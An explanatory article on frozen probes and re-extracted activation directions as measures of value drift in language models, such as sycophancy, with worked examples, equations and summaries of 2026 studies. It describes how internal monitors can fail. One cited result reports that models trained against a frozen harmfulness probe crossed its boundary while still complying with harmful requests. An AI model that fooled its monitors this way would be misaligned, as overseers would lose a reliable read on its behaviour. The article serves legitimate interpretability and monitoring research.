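# Frozen probes and re-extracted directions as measures of value drift in AI models

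## What are a frozen probe and a re-extracted direction?

Frozen probes and re-extracted directions are two ways of tracking a trait inside a language model as its developer continues to train it. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chat model five times in a year, each time on new data, and wants to know whether it has become more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users who are wrong. The developer could ask every version a few hundred questions and grade the replies. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) points out that repeating this throughout training takes a lot of resources, so researchers also look for a signal in the numbers a model computes while producing its reply.

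A frozen probe is a detector that the developer fits once, on an early version of a model, and applies unchanged to later versions. A re-extracted direction is a detector that the developer derives again from each version, using the same data and method. Either can measure sycophancy, and they can give different results for the same model.

### Activations, contrastive data and trait directions

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word). In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, each activation has 4,096 entries. A checkpoint is a saved state of the model at one point in its training, or one of its later versions. The developer above has six checkpoints, one from before the first fine-tuning (checkpoint 0) and one from after each round.

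Contrastive data are two sets of texts or prompts, one showing the trait and one showing its absence or opposite. Suppose a user writes that the earth is flat and asks what the model thinks. In the positive prompt, an instruction before the question tells the model to agree with whatever the user believes. In the negative prompt, the instruction tells it to correct the user's mistakes. Both prompts use the same question so that they differ only in the instruction. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that, on paired data, subtraction cancels whatever the two halves share. Here it removes the flat-earth topic and leaves the difference in attitude.

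Write $h_t(x)$ for the activation of checkpoint $t$ on text $x$ at a chosen layer, and $\mu_t^{+}$ and $\mu_t^{-}$ for the mean activations over the positive and negative sets. The trait direction is the difference of means:

$$v_t = \mu_t^{+} - \mu_t^{-}, \qquad d_t = \frac{v_t}{\lVert v_t \rVert}$$

The vector $d_t$ is the same direction rescaled to length one. A text's score is the dot product $h_t(x)\cdot d_t$, which measures how far the activation lies along that direction.

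Three more terms describe what can change between checkpoints. The class gap is the distance between the two means, measured along a stated direction. A baseline shift moves the activations of all texts, whether positive, negative or neutral. Rotation is the angle between the trait directions of two checkpoints. The cosine of this angle is the directions' cosine similarity, which is 1 when they are parallel and 0 when they are perpendicular.

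Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are the best-known trait directions of this kind. Lambert (2026) describes the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using sycophancy as the example. A strong language model reads a short description of the trait and writes pairs of system prompts, one to elicit the trait and one to suppress it. The model under study answers questions under both. The researcher averages the activations over the tokens of each answer, takes the difference between the means for the two kinds of prompt, and keeps the vector from the layer where adding it to the activations changes behaviour most. Projecting the activation at a prompt's last token onto this vector then predicts how strongly the coming answer will show the trait. A study of persona vectors can use either measure, since a researcher can store the vector and reuse it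 as a frozen probe or re-extract it at each checkpoint.

### Linear classifiers, and why they can point elsewhere

The other common detector is a linear classifier. It computes the score $w\cdot h + b$, where $w$ is a vector of weights and $b$ is an offset, and flags a text whose score reaches a threshold $\tau$. Logistic regression is the usual way to find the weights. As *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes, it fits them to the labels of all the training examples, whereas the difference of means uses only the two class centres.

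A least-squares classifier and a difference of means find different kinds of direction. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) distinguishes a direction that splits the activation space into two regions from one along which an activation has to move to pass from one class to the other. If $v$ is the difference between the class means and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations, the classifier points along $\Sigma^{-1}v$. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) shows what each method maximises. The classifier's direction is the one whose scores correlate best with the label. The difference of means gives the direction with the largest product of squared correlation and variance, so it gives little weight to a direction along which activations hardly vary, however well that direction predicts the label.

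An invented example with two coordinates shows how much the results can differ. The class means differ by 2 on the first coordinate and by 1 on the second. Within each class, the texts have a standard deviation of 4 on the first coordinate and 0.5 on the second. The difference of means is (2, 1), which leans towards the first coordinate, where the texts vary more. The classifier divides each difference by the variance, which gives (0.125, 4), so it relies almost entirely on the second coordinate. The angle between these two directions is about 62 degrees. It would be zero if the activations varied equally in all directions.

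In real models, the two methods can give directions that differ more. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) looked in Llama-3.1-8B for a signal of whether the model would obey the system's instruction or the user's when the two conflict. On the same data, the difference of means and logistic regression gave directions that were nearly at right angles, with a mean absolute cosine of 0.069 across layers. At their best layers, they classified 81% and 92% of cases correctly, respectively. This example may be extreme, because a classifier that saw only the type and wording of the conflict already reached 80%, almost as high as the difference of means. Still, comparing directions across checkpoints requires using one method throughout. Otherwise, a logistic regression direction from January and a difference-of-means direction from June could be nearly at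 right angles even if the model had not changed.

### AUC and the threshold

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual measure of how well scores separate two classes. It equals the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

Suppose three sycophantic replies score 2, 4 and 5 and three candid ones score 0, 1 and 3. The sycophantic reply scores higher in eight of the nine pairs of one sycophantic and one candid reply, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A threshold of 3.5 flags two of the sycophantic replies and none of the candid ones. If further fine-tuning adds 2 to every score, the order of the replies and the AUC stay the same, but the old threshold now flags all three sycophantic replies and one of the candid ones.

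AUC depends only on how a probe ranks examples, not on where the threshold is set. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) studies probes that screen prompts for harm, with a threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and tests whether the threshold still does so after the underlying model is updated. A good AUC at the new checkpoint doesn't show that it does. For the developer worried about sycophancy, "the probe still works" can therefore mean that it still ranks replies correctly, or that its threshold still gives the intended false-positive rate.

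### The two protocols

With a frozen probe, the developer proceeds as follows.

1. At checkpoint 0, choose a layer and run the contrastive data through the model.
2. Compute the direction $d_0$, or fit a classifier and set its threshold.
3. Store the direction, the threshold, the layer's number and any constants used to rescale the activations.
4. At each later checkpoint, run one unchanging set of test texts and read the activations at the layer with that number.
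5. Score them with the stored direction, and compare the scores with those of checkpoint 0.

With a frozen probe, the direction, threshold, texts and layer index stay fixed, and only the activations and the resulting scores change. The rescaling constants are easy to forget, but they should stay fixed too, because recomputing them on the successor would adapt part of the probe. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, standardises each coordinate by its mean and spread in the original model, then uses the same values and probe weights on the successor.

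The test texts can differ from the contrastive texts used to find the direction. Nghiem and colleagues take seven trait directions, including sycophancy, from the model before fine-tuning. They compute each direction from 150 positive and 150 negative activations, which they get by combining five system prompts of each kind with 30 questions. Every ten training steps, they run 115 neutral prompts through the model, average the activations at the last token, and record how far the average has moved along each stored direction. This measures the shift in the mean but doesn't give an AUC, because an AUC requires texts labelled as positive or negative.

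Re-extraction goes differently.

1. Fix the contrastive data, the layer index and the recipe, including which tokens to average and which method turns activations into a direction.
2. At each checkpoint, run the contrastive data through that checkpoint.
3. Compute new class means and a new direction $v_t$. If the recipe calls for a classifier, refit its weights and its threshold.
4. Compare the directions of different checkpoints by their cosine similarity, and use held-out texts to find the AUC that each direction reaches on its own checkpoint.

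Re-extraction uses the same data and layer index each time, but computes a new direction and sets any threshold again. The layer at that index may not keep the same function as the model changes. For example, layer 16 may function differently after five rounds of training.

"The same data" can also mean two things. The developer may feed every checkpoint identical finished texts, or may keep only the prompts the same and have each checkpoint write its own replies. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), by Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, used the second method to follow four traits, including sycophancy, through 17 checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3-7B. At each checkpoint the model wrote 100 replies per trait, from 20 prompts and five phrasings of the instruction. A second model graded the replies for the trait and for coherence, and only those that passed on both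 counts were used to compute the vector. This filter keeps gibberish out of the averages at early checkpoints, but it also means that no two vectors are computed from quite the same texts.

Fel and colleagues describe five levels of monitoring, and the two protocols are the lowest two. The first level reuses the original linear probe, and the second refits a linear probe at the same layer. The higher levels allow a nonlinear probe, then another layer, then another model. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) compares the two lowest levels across a reinforcement-learning run, where the frozen probe lost about twice as much as the refitted one.

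There are also options between freezing a probe and fitting a new one. Shire and Kim keep the direction and reset only the threshold, using stored harmless prompts that need no new labels. Another option is to continue training the old probe from its existing weights. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tested this on a small scale, across question sets rather than checkpoints. Without any changes, a probe trained on one set of exam questions did nearly as well on another set as it did after further training on 19 of the new questions. An updated probe is hard to interpret as a measure of drift. After a few training steps, its weights are still close to where they started, so successive versions can look alike even when a probe trained from scratch would have found a different direction.

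### Three meanings of drift

People who say that a model's values have drifted may mean any of three changes, and the answer to the developer's question about sycophancy can depend on each of them.

The model may express the trait more or less. Expression is how strongly or how often the trait appears in ordinary use, such as how often the model gives up a correct answer because a user objects. Most people who worry about value drift are worried about changes in expression.

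The model may encode the trait differently. It might flatter users exactly as often as before, while the difference between flattering and candid text lies along another direction in its activations, or the gap between the activations for the two kinds of text is wider or narrower. To separate this from behaviour, Moskvoretskii and colleagues report both the share of replies that show the trait on request and the effect of adding the extracted vector to the activations at each checkpoint, and they find that the two don't rise together.

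The test material may also come to mean something different to the model. An instruction to be supportive might draw empty praise from checkpoint 0 but tactful correction from checkpoint 5. The wording of the contrastive prompts would not have changed, but they would no longer contrast sycophancy with candour, so a direction derived from them would measure something else while still being labelled "sycophancy".

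A trait direction is a difference between two averages over some hundreds of texts. A value, in the everyday sense, governs what someone does across many situations, including ones that nobody wrote a prompt for. The direction is a proxy for the value, and it may pick up other differences between the two sets of texts. Tsatsos's probes for harmful requests flagged between 29% and 42% of prompts that merely sounded harmful, so they were partly detecting harmful-sounding wording. Sycophancy directions have the same problem. In one pair of replies that Fel and colleagues use, the sycophantic reply apologises for a mistake and changes its answer, while the other disagrees and keeps its original answer, so a direction computed from such pairs could be tracking apology.

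Behavioural evidence makes the proxy believable. Fel and colleagues added multiples of their sycophancy direction to a model's activations and measured how often it changed its answer after a challenge. The rate ranged from 90% down to 0%. A random direction lowered it only to 43%, which supports the sycophancy direction but also shows that the control was necessary, since even a random direction had a considerable effect. A direction that separates the classes well still needs such a test. In a four-conflict experiment by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, the direction that separated the classes best raised obedience to the system's instruction only from 13% to 16%, while an average of several weaker probes raised it to 53%. Steering at checkpoint 0 also validates the direction only at that checkpoint. Nghiem and colleagues use their monitor to decide when a checkpoint needs a behavioural evaluation.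 This seems the right way to use a monitor, and it means the developer with six checkpoints will still have to grade some replies.

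## What can each measure detect in principle?

Researchers sometimes apply both protocols to the same checkpoints. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) does this to study why fine-tuning weakens a model's refusal of harmful requests. Its "anchored" analysis uses the original model's refusal directions as frozen probes, and its "comparative" analysis re-extracts the directions from the fine-tuned model. Two short identities show which changes each protocol can detect.

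### The frozen class gap combines separation and rotation

Write $g_t$ for the frozen class gap, which is the gap along the stored direction $d_0$, and $\theta_t$ for the angle between the old difference of means $v_0$ and the new one $v_t$. Then

$$g_t = \mu_t^{+}\cdot d_0 - \mu_t^{-}\cdot d_0 = v_t\cdot d_0 = \lVert v_t\rVert\cos\theta_t .$$

The frozen gap equals the length of the new difference times its cosine with the old one. Re-extraction gives both numbers separately, so a developer can use them to calculate the frozen gap on the same texts without running the frozen probe. The developer can't recover the two numbers from the gap alone, because many combinations of length and angle give the same gap.

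Suppose the frozen sycophancy gap falls from 4 at checkpoint 0 to 2 at checkpoint 5. The difference of means may have kept its direction and shrunk to a length of 2, or kept its length of 4 and turned by 60 degrees. It may even have doubled to a length of 8 and turned by about 76 degrees. The means for flattering and candid replies would then be twice as far apart, even though the frozen gap had halved.

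Small rotations reduce the gap only slightly. A rotation of 20 degrees reduces it by 6%, and one of 35 degrees by 18%. At 90 degrees the gap is zero. Beyond 90 degrees it is negative, so the frozen direction would on average score candid replies above flattering ones.

The identity is exact when the frozen probe is itself a difference of means. A frozen classifier has its own weight vector $w$, and its gap is $v_t\cdot w$, which depends on the angle between $v_t$ and $w$. That angle need not start at zero. Suppose the classifier starts 62 degrees away from the difference of means, which then turns 20 degrees towards it without changing length. The classifier's gap grows by 58%, even though the cosine between the earlier and later differences of means has fallen to 0.94.

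Tsatsos compared the cosine with how much separation between safe and unsafe prompts old probes kept when transferred to new models. The comparison covered four base models and the reasoning models that DeepSeek distilled from them by fine-tuning on text written by a stronger model. If rotation had been the only influence, the old probes would have kept 82% to 86% of the new models' separation, but they kept 88% to 98%. The probes were logistic regressions, so the cosine between differences of means was only a rough guide to how much separation they would lose, and in these models it overestimated that loss.

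### A shift common to all texts cancels out

Now suppose that fine-tuning adds the same vector $b$ to the activation of every text. The new difference of means is

$$(\mu^{+}+b)-(\mu^{-}+b)=\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}.$$

Re-extraction therefore returns the old direction at its old length, with a cosine of 1, however large $b$ is. The frozen class gap is also a difference between classes, so it doesn't change, and neither does the frozen AUC. A developer who checks only gaps, cosines and AUCs will miss the shift under either protocol.

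Scores on neutral text can reveal it. Write $m_t$ for the mean activation of checkpoint $t$ on a fixed set of neutral prompts. The frozen neutral score is $m_t\cdot d_0$, and the shift changes it by

$$b\cdot d_0=\lVert b\rVert\cos\varphi ,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the shift and the stored direction. Nghiem and colleagues monitor this score. A shift at right angles to the stored direction leaves even this score unchanged.

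Fine-tuning does produce such shifts. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts or risky financial advice. The study subtracted each original model's activations from those of its fine-tuned version at the first five tokens of 10,000 samples of unrelated text, then averaged the differences. Adding this average to the model's activations as it wrote produced text resembling the fine-tuning data. One model, asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, recommended high-growth stocks. The fine-tuning had thus left a trace in the activations even on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of this trace.

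A shift in scores can greatly change how often a probe with a fixed threshold flags harmless prompts. Shire and Kim compared models before and after public updates in 18 settings. In the worst one, the share of harmless prompts that the frozen threshold flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, though the AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any setting. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve of constant width, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations would cause that rise. Real updates also change the width of the curve, and Shire and Kim needed both the mean and the standard deviation to account for the rates they measured.

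The cancellation is complete only when both classes move equally. If the positive mean moves by $b^{+}$ and the negative mean by $b^{-}$, the new difference is $v_0+b^{+}-b^{-}$, so re-extraction detects only the difference between the two movements. This matters for sycophancy because a model that already flatters heavily on instruction has little room to flatter more. Suppose the means start at 2 and −2 along the stored direction. If general sycophancy rises, the positive mean might gain only 0.5 while the negative mean gains 2.5. The difference would shrink from 4 to 2, and a researcher looking only at re-extracted vectors might conclude that the model's representation of the trait had weakened.

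Scores from one class alone are ambiguous in another way. In the same example, the positive mean falls from 2 to 1 whether all texts shift by −1 or the two classes move towards each other until the gap between them halves. Asif and Amiri's anchored measure uses only harmful prompts. After they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples, its activations on harmful prompts had a smaller component along the original refusal directions. Either a general shift or a narrower gap could produce that drop. Their comparative analysis showed that the refusal directions had also turned, so the change can't have been only a general shift.

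### Five changes in two dimensions

An example with two coordinates shows how the readings combine. At checkpoint 0, the positive mean is (2, 0), the negative mean is (−2, 0) and the neutral mean is (0, 0). The difference of means is (4, 0), and the stored direction is (1, 0). Each of the following could happen during later training.

- A. The model becomes more sycophantic in everything it writes. All three means move by (1.5, 0).
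- B. The model encodes sycophancy along another direction, at the same strength. The difference of means turns by 60 degrees, to (2, 3.46), and the neutral mean stays where it was.
- C. The model distinguishes sycophantic from candid text less sharply. The difference shrinks to (2, 0).
- D. Something unrelated to sycophancy changes, such as the formality of the model's prose, and this change happens to have a component along the stored direction. All three means move by (1.5, 0).
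- E. The positive prompts come to evoke something else, such as tactful correction. The difference of means becomes (2, 3.46).

| Change | Frozen neutral score | Frozen class gap | Length of new difference | Cosine with old direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 0, for comparison | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| A. More sycophancy everywhere | 1.5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| B. Rotated representation | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
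| C. Weaker separation | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| D. Unrelated shift | 1.5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| E. Prompts with a new meaning | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |

Change A, the one the developer was worried about, affects neither re-extracted number. A re-extraction study could find a cosine of 1 at every checkpoint even if the model had become much more sycophantic. Change A does affect the frozen neutral score, but D affects it equally.

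Change D is easy to produce because trait directions overlap. In the models that Nghiem and colleagues studied, directions for desirable traits had positive cosines with one another and cosines between −0.20 and −0.45 with directions for undesirable traits. If another trait's direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the sycophancy direction, a movement of 5 units along it adds 1.5 to the sycophancy score, even if the model has not become more sycophantic.

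### Telling rotation from weaker separation

A frozen probe's class gap is 2 for both a rotated representation (B) and weaker separation (C), so it can't distinguish them. Re-extraction can, because the new direction's length and its cosine with the original direction differ between the two cases. Sampling noise and the choice of coordinates also affect the cosine, so the cases are harder to tell apart in a real model than in the table.

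The AUC of a refitted probe gives similar information. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 in every direction, a gap of 4 gives an AUC of 0.97 and a gap of 2 gives 0.83. The AUC of a frozen direction falls from 0.97 to 0.83 after either the rotation or the halving of the separation, while the AUC of a refitted direction falls only when the separation halves.

Real results are usually mixed. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, reinforcement learning on coding tasks lowered the frozen probe's performance from 0.864 to 0.714 and the refitted probe's from 0.864 to 0.792. Pure rotation would have left the refitted probe's performance unchanged, and a uniform loss of separation would have lowered both equally. The paper explicitly declines to attribute the refitted probe's loss of 0.072 to lost information and the frozen probe's additional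 loss of 0.078 to rotation. The additional loss could also come from a change in how widely activations scatter along the old probe's direction.

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, reports a result much closer to pure rotation. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a version trained further by reinforcement learning, taking the difference of means between 200 reasoning problems and 200 factual questions in each model. Across 28 layers, the cosine between the two models' differences averaged 0.453, an angle of about 63 degrees, with a low of 0.173. A probe fitted to either model still reached an AUC of 1.00. If the length of the difference stayed the same, a frozen direction would have kept 45% of its gap on average and 17% at the worst layer.

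A perfect AUC doesn't show that the length stayed the same. At layer 18 of the original model, the two groups' mean scores were 39.46 units apart and the groups hardly overlapped. When groups are that far apart, the gap can shrink a lot before the AUC begins to fall. Researchers who want to rule out weaker separation should report both the AUC and the length of the new difference, preferably in units of the scatter within each group.

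### Telling more sycophancy from an unrelated shift

Greater sycophancy (A) and an unrelated shift (D) agree on all four readings. In the example they also produce the same means, so no calculation on those means can tell them apart. The developer needs other evidence, and the most direct way to get it is to grade the model's replies.

Nghiem and colleagues found a real pair like this. They combined their seven trait scores into a single number, the amount of drift along the main axis on which fine-tuned models differed. Two fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B both scored about 0.49. The one they trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, while the one trained on subtly wrong professional advice did so 29.2% of the time. The seven separate scores did distinguish the two models, which suggests that a developer tracking sycophancy should store directions for other traits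 too.

The direction of the whole shift also helps, because in 4,096 dimensions two shifts that agree along the stored direction usually differ elsewhere. A shift of length 1.5 straight along the sycophancy direction raises the neutral score by 1.5, and so does a shift of length 15 that has a cosine of 0.1 with that direction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) studies student models that take on a trait from a teacher model's outputs even after researchers have filtered those outputs. During training, it measures the cosine between the shift that fine-tuning causes in the student, under a neutral system prompt, and the shift that a trait-specific prompt causes in the reference model. A high cosine makes A more plausible than D, since most of the student's movement then resembles the effect of asking for the trait, but it doesn't show how the student behaves.

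Training can shift a model's activations along a stored direction instead of changing its behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that when models were trained to satisfy a frozen harmfulness probe, their activations crossed the probe's boundary, but the models kept complying with harmful requests.

A developer who has kept checkpoint 0 can use it to read the later model's replies. Let $a_t(y)$ be the mean activation of checkpoint $t$ when it reads reply $y$, and let $y_0$ and $y_t$ be the replies that checkpoints 0 and $t$ write to the same prompt. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, split the total change in two:

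$$a_t(y_t)-a_0(y_0)=\big[a_0(y_t)-a_0(y_0)\big]+\big[a_t(y_t)-a_0(y_t)\big].$$

The first bracket compares different replies read by checkpoint 0, and the second compares the same text read by different checkpoints. If the model has become more sycophantic, its replies should score higher on the sycophancy direction even when checkpoint 0 reads them. If D is the explanation, most of the rise in score should come from the second bracket.

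The two parts can differ greatly in size. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned an advice model on model-written replies selected for taking the same approach as human advisers, then measured its movement along a direction associated with the ordinary assistant persona. The change in the replies accounted for about −0.06 standard deviations, and the change in the reader for about −0.63. In models trained to imitate human replies word for word, the change in the replies accounted for −0.48 to −0.54. However, checkpoint 0's direction may respond to apologies or other surface features of the replies, and Kumar and colleagues warn that the change attributed to the reader can include a change in the coordinates the model uses.

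### Telling a rotated representation from prompts with a new meaning

A rotated representation (B) and prompts with a new meaning (E) also give identical readings. In both, the frozen gap halves, the new difference is as long as the old one, and the cosine is 0.5. The developer should replace the old direction after B, because the new direction is now the correct one for sycophancy, but after E the new direction measures something else and the old one may still be right.

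The new direction can have a high AUC whether or not the model still treats the prompts in the same way, because a model can separate two sets of prompts for many reasons. In Nabi's data, a classifier that used only word counts reached an AUC of 0.991, so a fresh probe could score almost perfectly on either checkpoint by using vocabulary.

The developer could instead read checkpoint 5's replies to the positive prompts. If those replies no longer flatter anyone, the prompts have stopped working as intended. The developer could also compute a direction from finished replies that people have independently labelled as sycophantic or candid. B is more likely if this direction has turned in the same way, and E is more likely if it has stayed close to the old direction.

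### Scoring each checkpoint along its own direction

It may seem fair to score each checkpoint's neutral text along that checkpoint's own direction, since each direction fits its own model best. The trouble is that the change in the score then mixes movement of the model with movement of the ruler. Adding and subtracting $m_t\cdot d_0$ separates them:

$$m_t\cdot d_t-m_0\cdot d_0=\underbrace{(m_t-m_0)\cdot d_0}_{\text{movement of the model}}+\underbrace{m_t\cdot(d_t-d_0)}_{\text{movement of the ruler}} .$$

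The model term is the change in the frozen neutral score. The ruler term can be large even when the model's neutral activations haven't changed. It was zero in B and E only because the neutral mean was at the origin, which is rarely true of real activations.

If the neutral mean instead stays at (3, 10) while the trait direction turns by 60 degrees, from (1, 0) to about (0.5, 0.87), the neutral score rises from 3 to 10.16. A graph of sycophancy over time would show it more than tripling, although the model's activations on neutral text had not changed.

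A small rotation can have a similar effect if the neutral mean is far from the origin. The ruler term can be as large as $2\lVert m_t\rVert\sin(\theta_t/2)$. With a neutral mean 50 units from the origin, a 5-degree rotation can change the score by up to 4.4, which is more than the class gap of 4. The risk also varies between models. Nghiem and colleagues found that the average activation was about 80 times as long in some models as in others, and they divided their drift scores by this length before comparing models.

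The split also depends on the order of the steps. Suppose the neutral mean moves from (3, 10) to (4.5, 10) while the direction turns by 60 degrees. The score rises by 7.91. Along the old direction, the model's movement accounts for 1.5 of this and the ruler for 6.41. One can equally well measure the model's movement along the new direction and the ruler's movement at the old neutral mean:

$$m_t\cdot d_t-m_0\cdot d_0=(m_t-m_0)\cdot d_t+m_0\cdot(d_t-d_0).$$

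The model now accounts for 0.75 and the ruler for 7.16. Both splits are correct. They differ in how they assign the part of the change that comes from the model and the ruler moving together, so a researcher has to state which split a graph shows.

People who measure attitudes by questionnaire met this problem decades ago. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* traces it to work on organisational change by Golembiewski in 1976, which distinguished recalibration of a scale from a change in what the scale is about. In 1979 Howard and colleagues studied a course meant to reduce dogmatism, after which participants rated themselves as more dogmatic. The researchers suspected that the participants' standards had changed and proposed a "then-test", in which people rate their earlier selves again after the course, by their new standards. The difference between the later rating and the then-test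 corresponds to the model term along the new direction, $(m_t-m_0)\cdot d_t$. A person has to remember an earlier state, but a developer can run the same neutral prompts through a saved checkpoint and calculate $m_0\cdot d_t$ exactly.

Subtracting a mean from the activations before scoring them doesn't automatically solve the problem. Nabi's scores are relative to the mean activation of the training examples, which is why the two groups came out at −19.73 and +19.73. Subtracting each checkpoint's own neutral mean makes the neutral score zero at every checkpoint, so any general rise in sycophancy disappears from the scores. Subtracting checkpoint 0's neutral mean throughout removes the ruler term from the second split and leaves $(m_t-m_0)\cdot d_t$, which is zero if the neutral mean hasn't moved but still uses a different direction at each checkpoint.

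The score along the moving direction is sometimes the better choice. Suppose training rotates every activation by 60 degrees about the origin, so the neutral mean and the trait direction turn together. The neutral mean goes from (3, 10) to (−7.16, 7.60), and the frozen neutral score falls from 3 to −7.16. The new model still scores 3 along its own direction, because the model term of −10.16 and the ruler term of +10.16 cancel. This constant score is correct, since the relation between neutral text and the trait hasn't changed. The frozen score wrongly shows a large drop in sycophancy.

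## What does a frozen probe still measure in a later model?

A developer can use a frozen sycophancy probe from checkpoint 0 to distinguish flattering replies from candid ones by checkpoint 5's activations. The developer can also compare the two checkpoints' average probe scores on neutral prompts, and may conclude from a rise that the later model flatters more. Experiments published in 2026 support the first use much better than the second.

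### Does the old probe still separate the classes?

Tsatsos tested this in October 2026 on four base models, which are trained only to continue text. Each had two successors. One was the reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from it using about 800,000 samples prepared with the larger R1 model. The other was the chat model that the base model's developer released. Tsatsos fitted a probe for harmful requests on each base model and applied it unchanged to both successors.

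A probe for harmful requests can succeed just by detecting alarming words. XSTest, a public test set, makes this harder because its 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts share such words. One safe prompt is about how to kill a Python process, and its unsafe counterpart is about how to kill a person. Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups by type, trained each probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth. The probe's input was the average activation over a prompt's last eight tokens at one layer. For comparison, Tsatsos trained a new probe on each successor model.

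| Base model | Successor | Rotation | AUC, old probe on base | AUC, old probe on successor | AUC, new probe on successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Chat | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
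| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The old probes did about as well on the successors as on the models they came from. Their AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, although the difference-of-means direction had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. The size of the rotation predicted the change in AUC poorly. Small losses are still possible, because the test had only 450 prompts. For the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval includes losses of up to 0.045, and Tsatsos notes that the true uncertainty is wider because the eight training sets overlap.

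The new probe outperformed the old one on all eight successors, because fine-tuning had made safe and unsafe prompts easier to tell apart. In the distilled Llama model, the old probe's AUC fell slightly, from 0.908 to 0.897, while a new probe reached 0.930. A developer with only the old probe would think the separation had shrunk a little when it had grown. An old probe's AUC can stay steady even when the model has changed, because growth in the separation can nearly cancel the effect of a rotation in its direction.

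Tsatsos repeated the test on prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark for needless refusals. The probes, trained on all of XSTest, had to separate 655 toxic prompts from 1,319 harmless ones that sound harmful. Their AUCs were lower here, at 0.669 to 0.840 on the base models, but they again transferred well. On the successors, the AUC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053, and it rose in six of the eight cases. On the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B, the old probe rose from 0.702 to 0.755, about half the gain from a new probe, which reached 0.815. Refitting didn't always help. On the chat version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the old probe reached 0.763 and the new one only 0.735, perhaps because the new probe had fitted peculiarities of XSTest.

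A probe that transfers to a later model keeps its faults, and some of what transfers may be sensitivity to wording. On XSTest, a classifier that saw only the text of the prompts reached an AUC of 0.728, well below all of the probes. On OR-Bench, the same kind of classifier reached 0.640, only slightly below the Llama probe's 0.669.

The good transfer may also depend on the kind of training. Tsatsos tried checkpoints trained by reinforcement learning alone, but their activations were almost identical to those of the base models (cosines of at least 0.9998), so they couldn't show whether a probe still works after reinforcement learning changes a model substantially. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, reinforcement learning on coding tasks weakened a frozen probe, though that probe measured a different property. A developer should therefore measure transfer for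 each trait and each kind of training.

### Why the probes kept more separation than the angle predicted

To compare the loss with the rotation, Tsatsos converted each AUC into a separation $d'$, which is the distance between the class means in units of the scatter within a class. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width, then

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad d'=\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC}),$$

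where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The conversion is useful because AUC squeezes differences together near its upper end. In the distilled Llama model, AUCs of 0.897 and 0.930 look close, but they correspond to separations of 1.79 and 2.09. The old probe therefore kept about 86% of what a new probe could find. Tsatsos computed the ratio for each of the eight test groups and averaged, which gives 88%.

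For the four distilled models, in table order, the old probes kept 98%, 88%, 92% and 95% of the separation, compared with the 82%, 82%, 86% and 86% predicted from the cosines of the rotations.

The cosine is the right prediction only if the probe points along the old difference of means and the activations scatter equally in all directions. Neither condition holds for these probes, which are logistic regressions. If fine-tuning changes the difference of means by adding a component perpendicular to a probe's weights, the angle grows but the probe's class gap stays the same.

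The fraction of the available separation that the old probe keeps depends on how much a new probe can gain from the component that fine-tuning added. Suppose the old difference of means is (4, 0), and the old probe uses only the first coordinate, which has a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Fine-tuning changes the difference to (4, 2.5), which turns it by 32 degrees. The old probe still separates the class means by 4 standard deviations.

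- If the texts also have a standard deviation of 1 on the second coordinate, a new probe combines the two coordinates and reaches 4.72. The old probe keeps 85% of this, exactly as the cosine predicts.
- If they have a standard deviation of 3 on the second coordinate, a new probe gains little from it and reaches only 4.09. The old probe keeps 98%.

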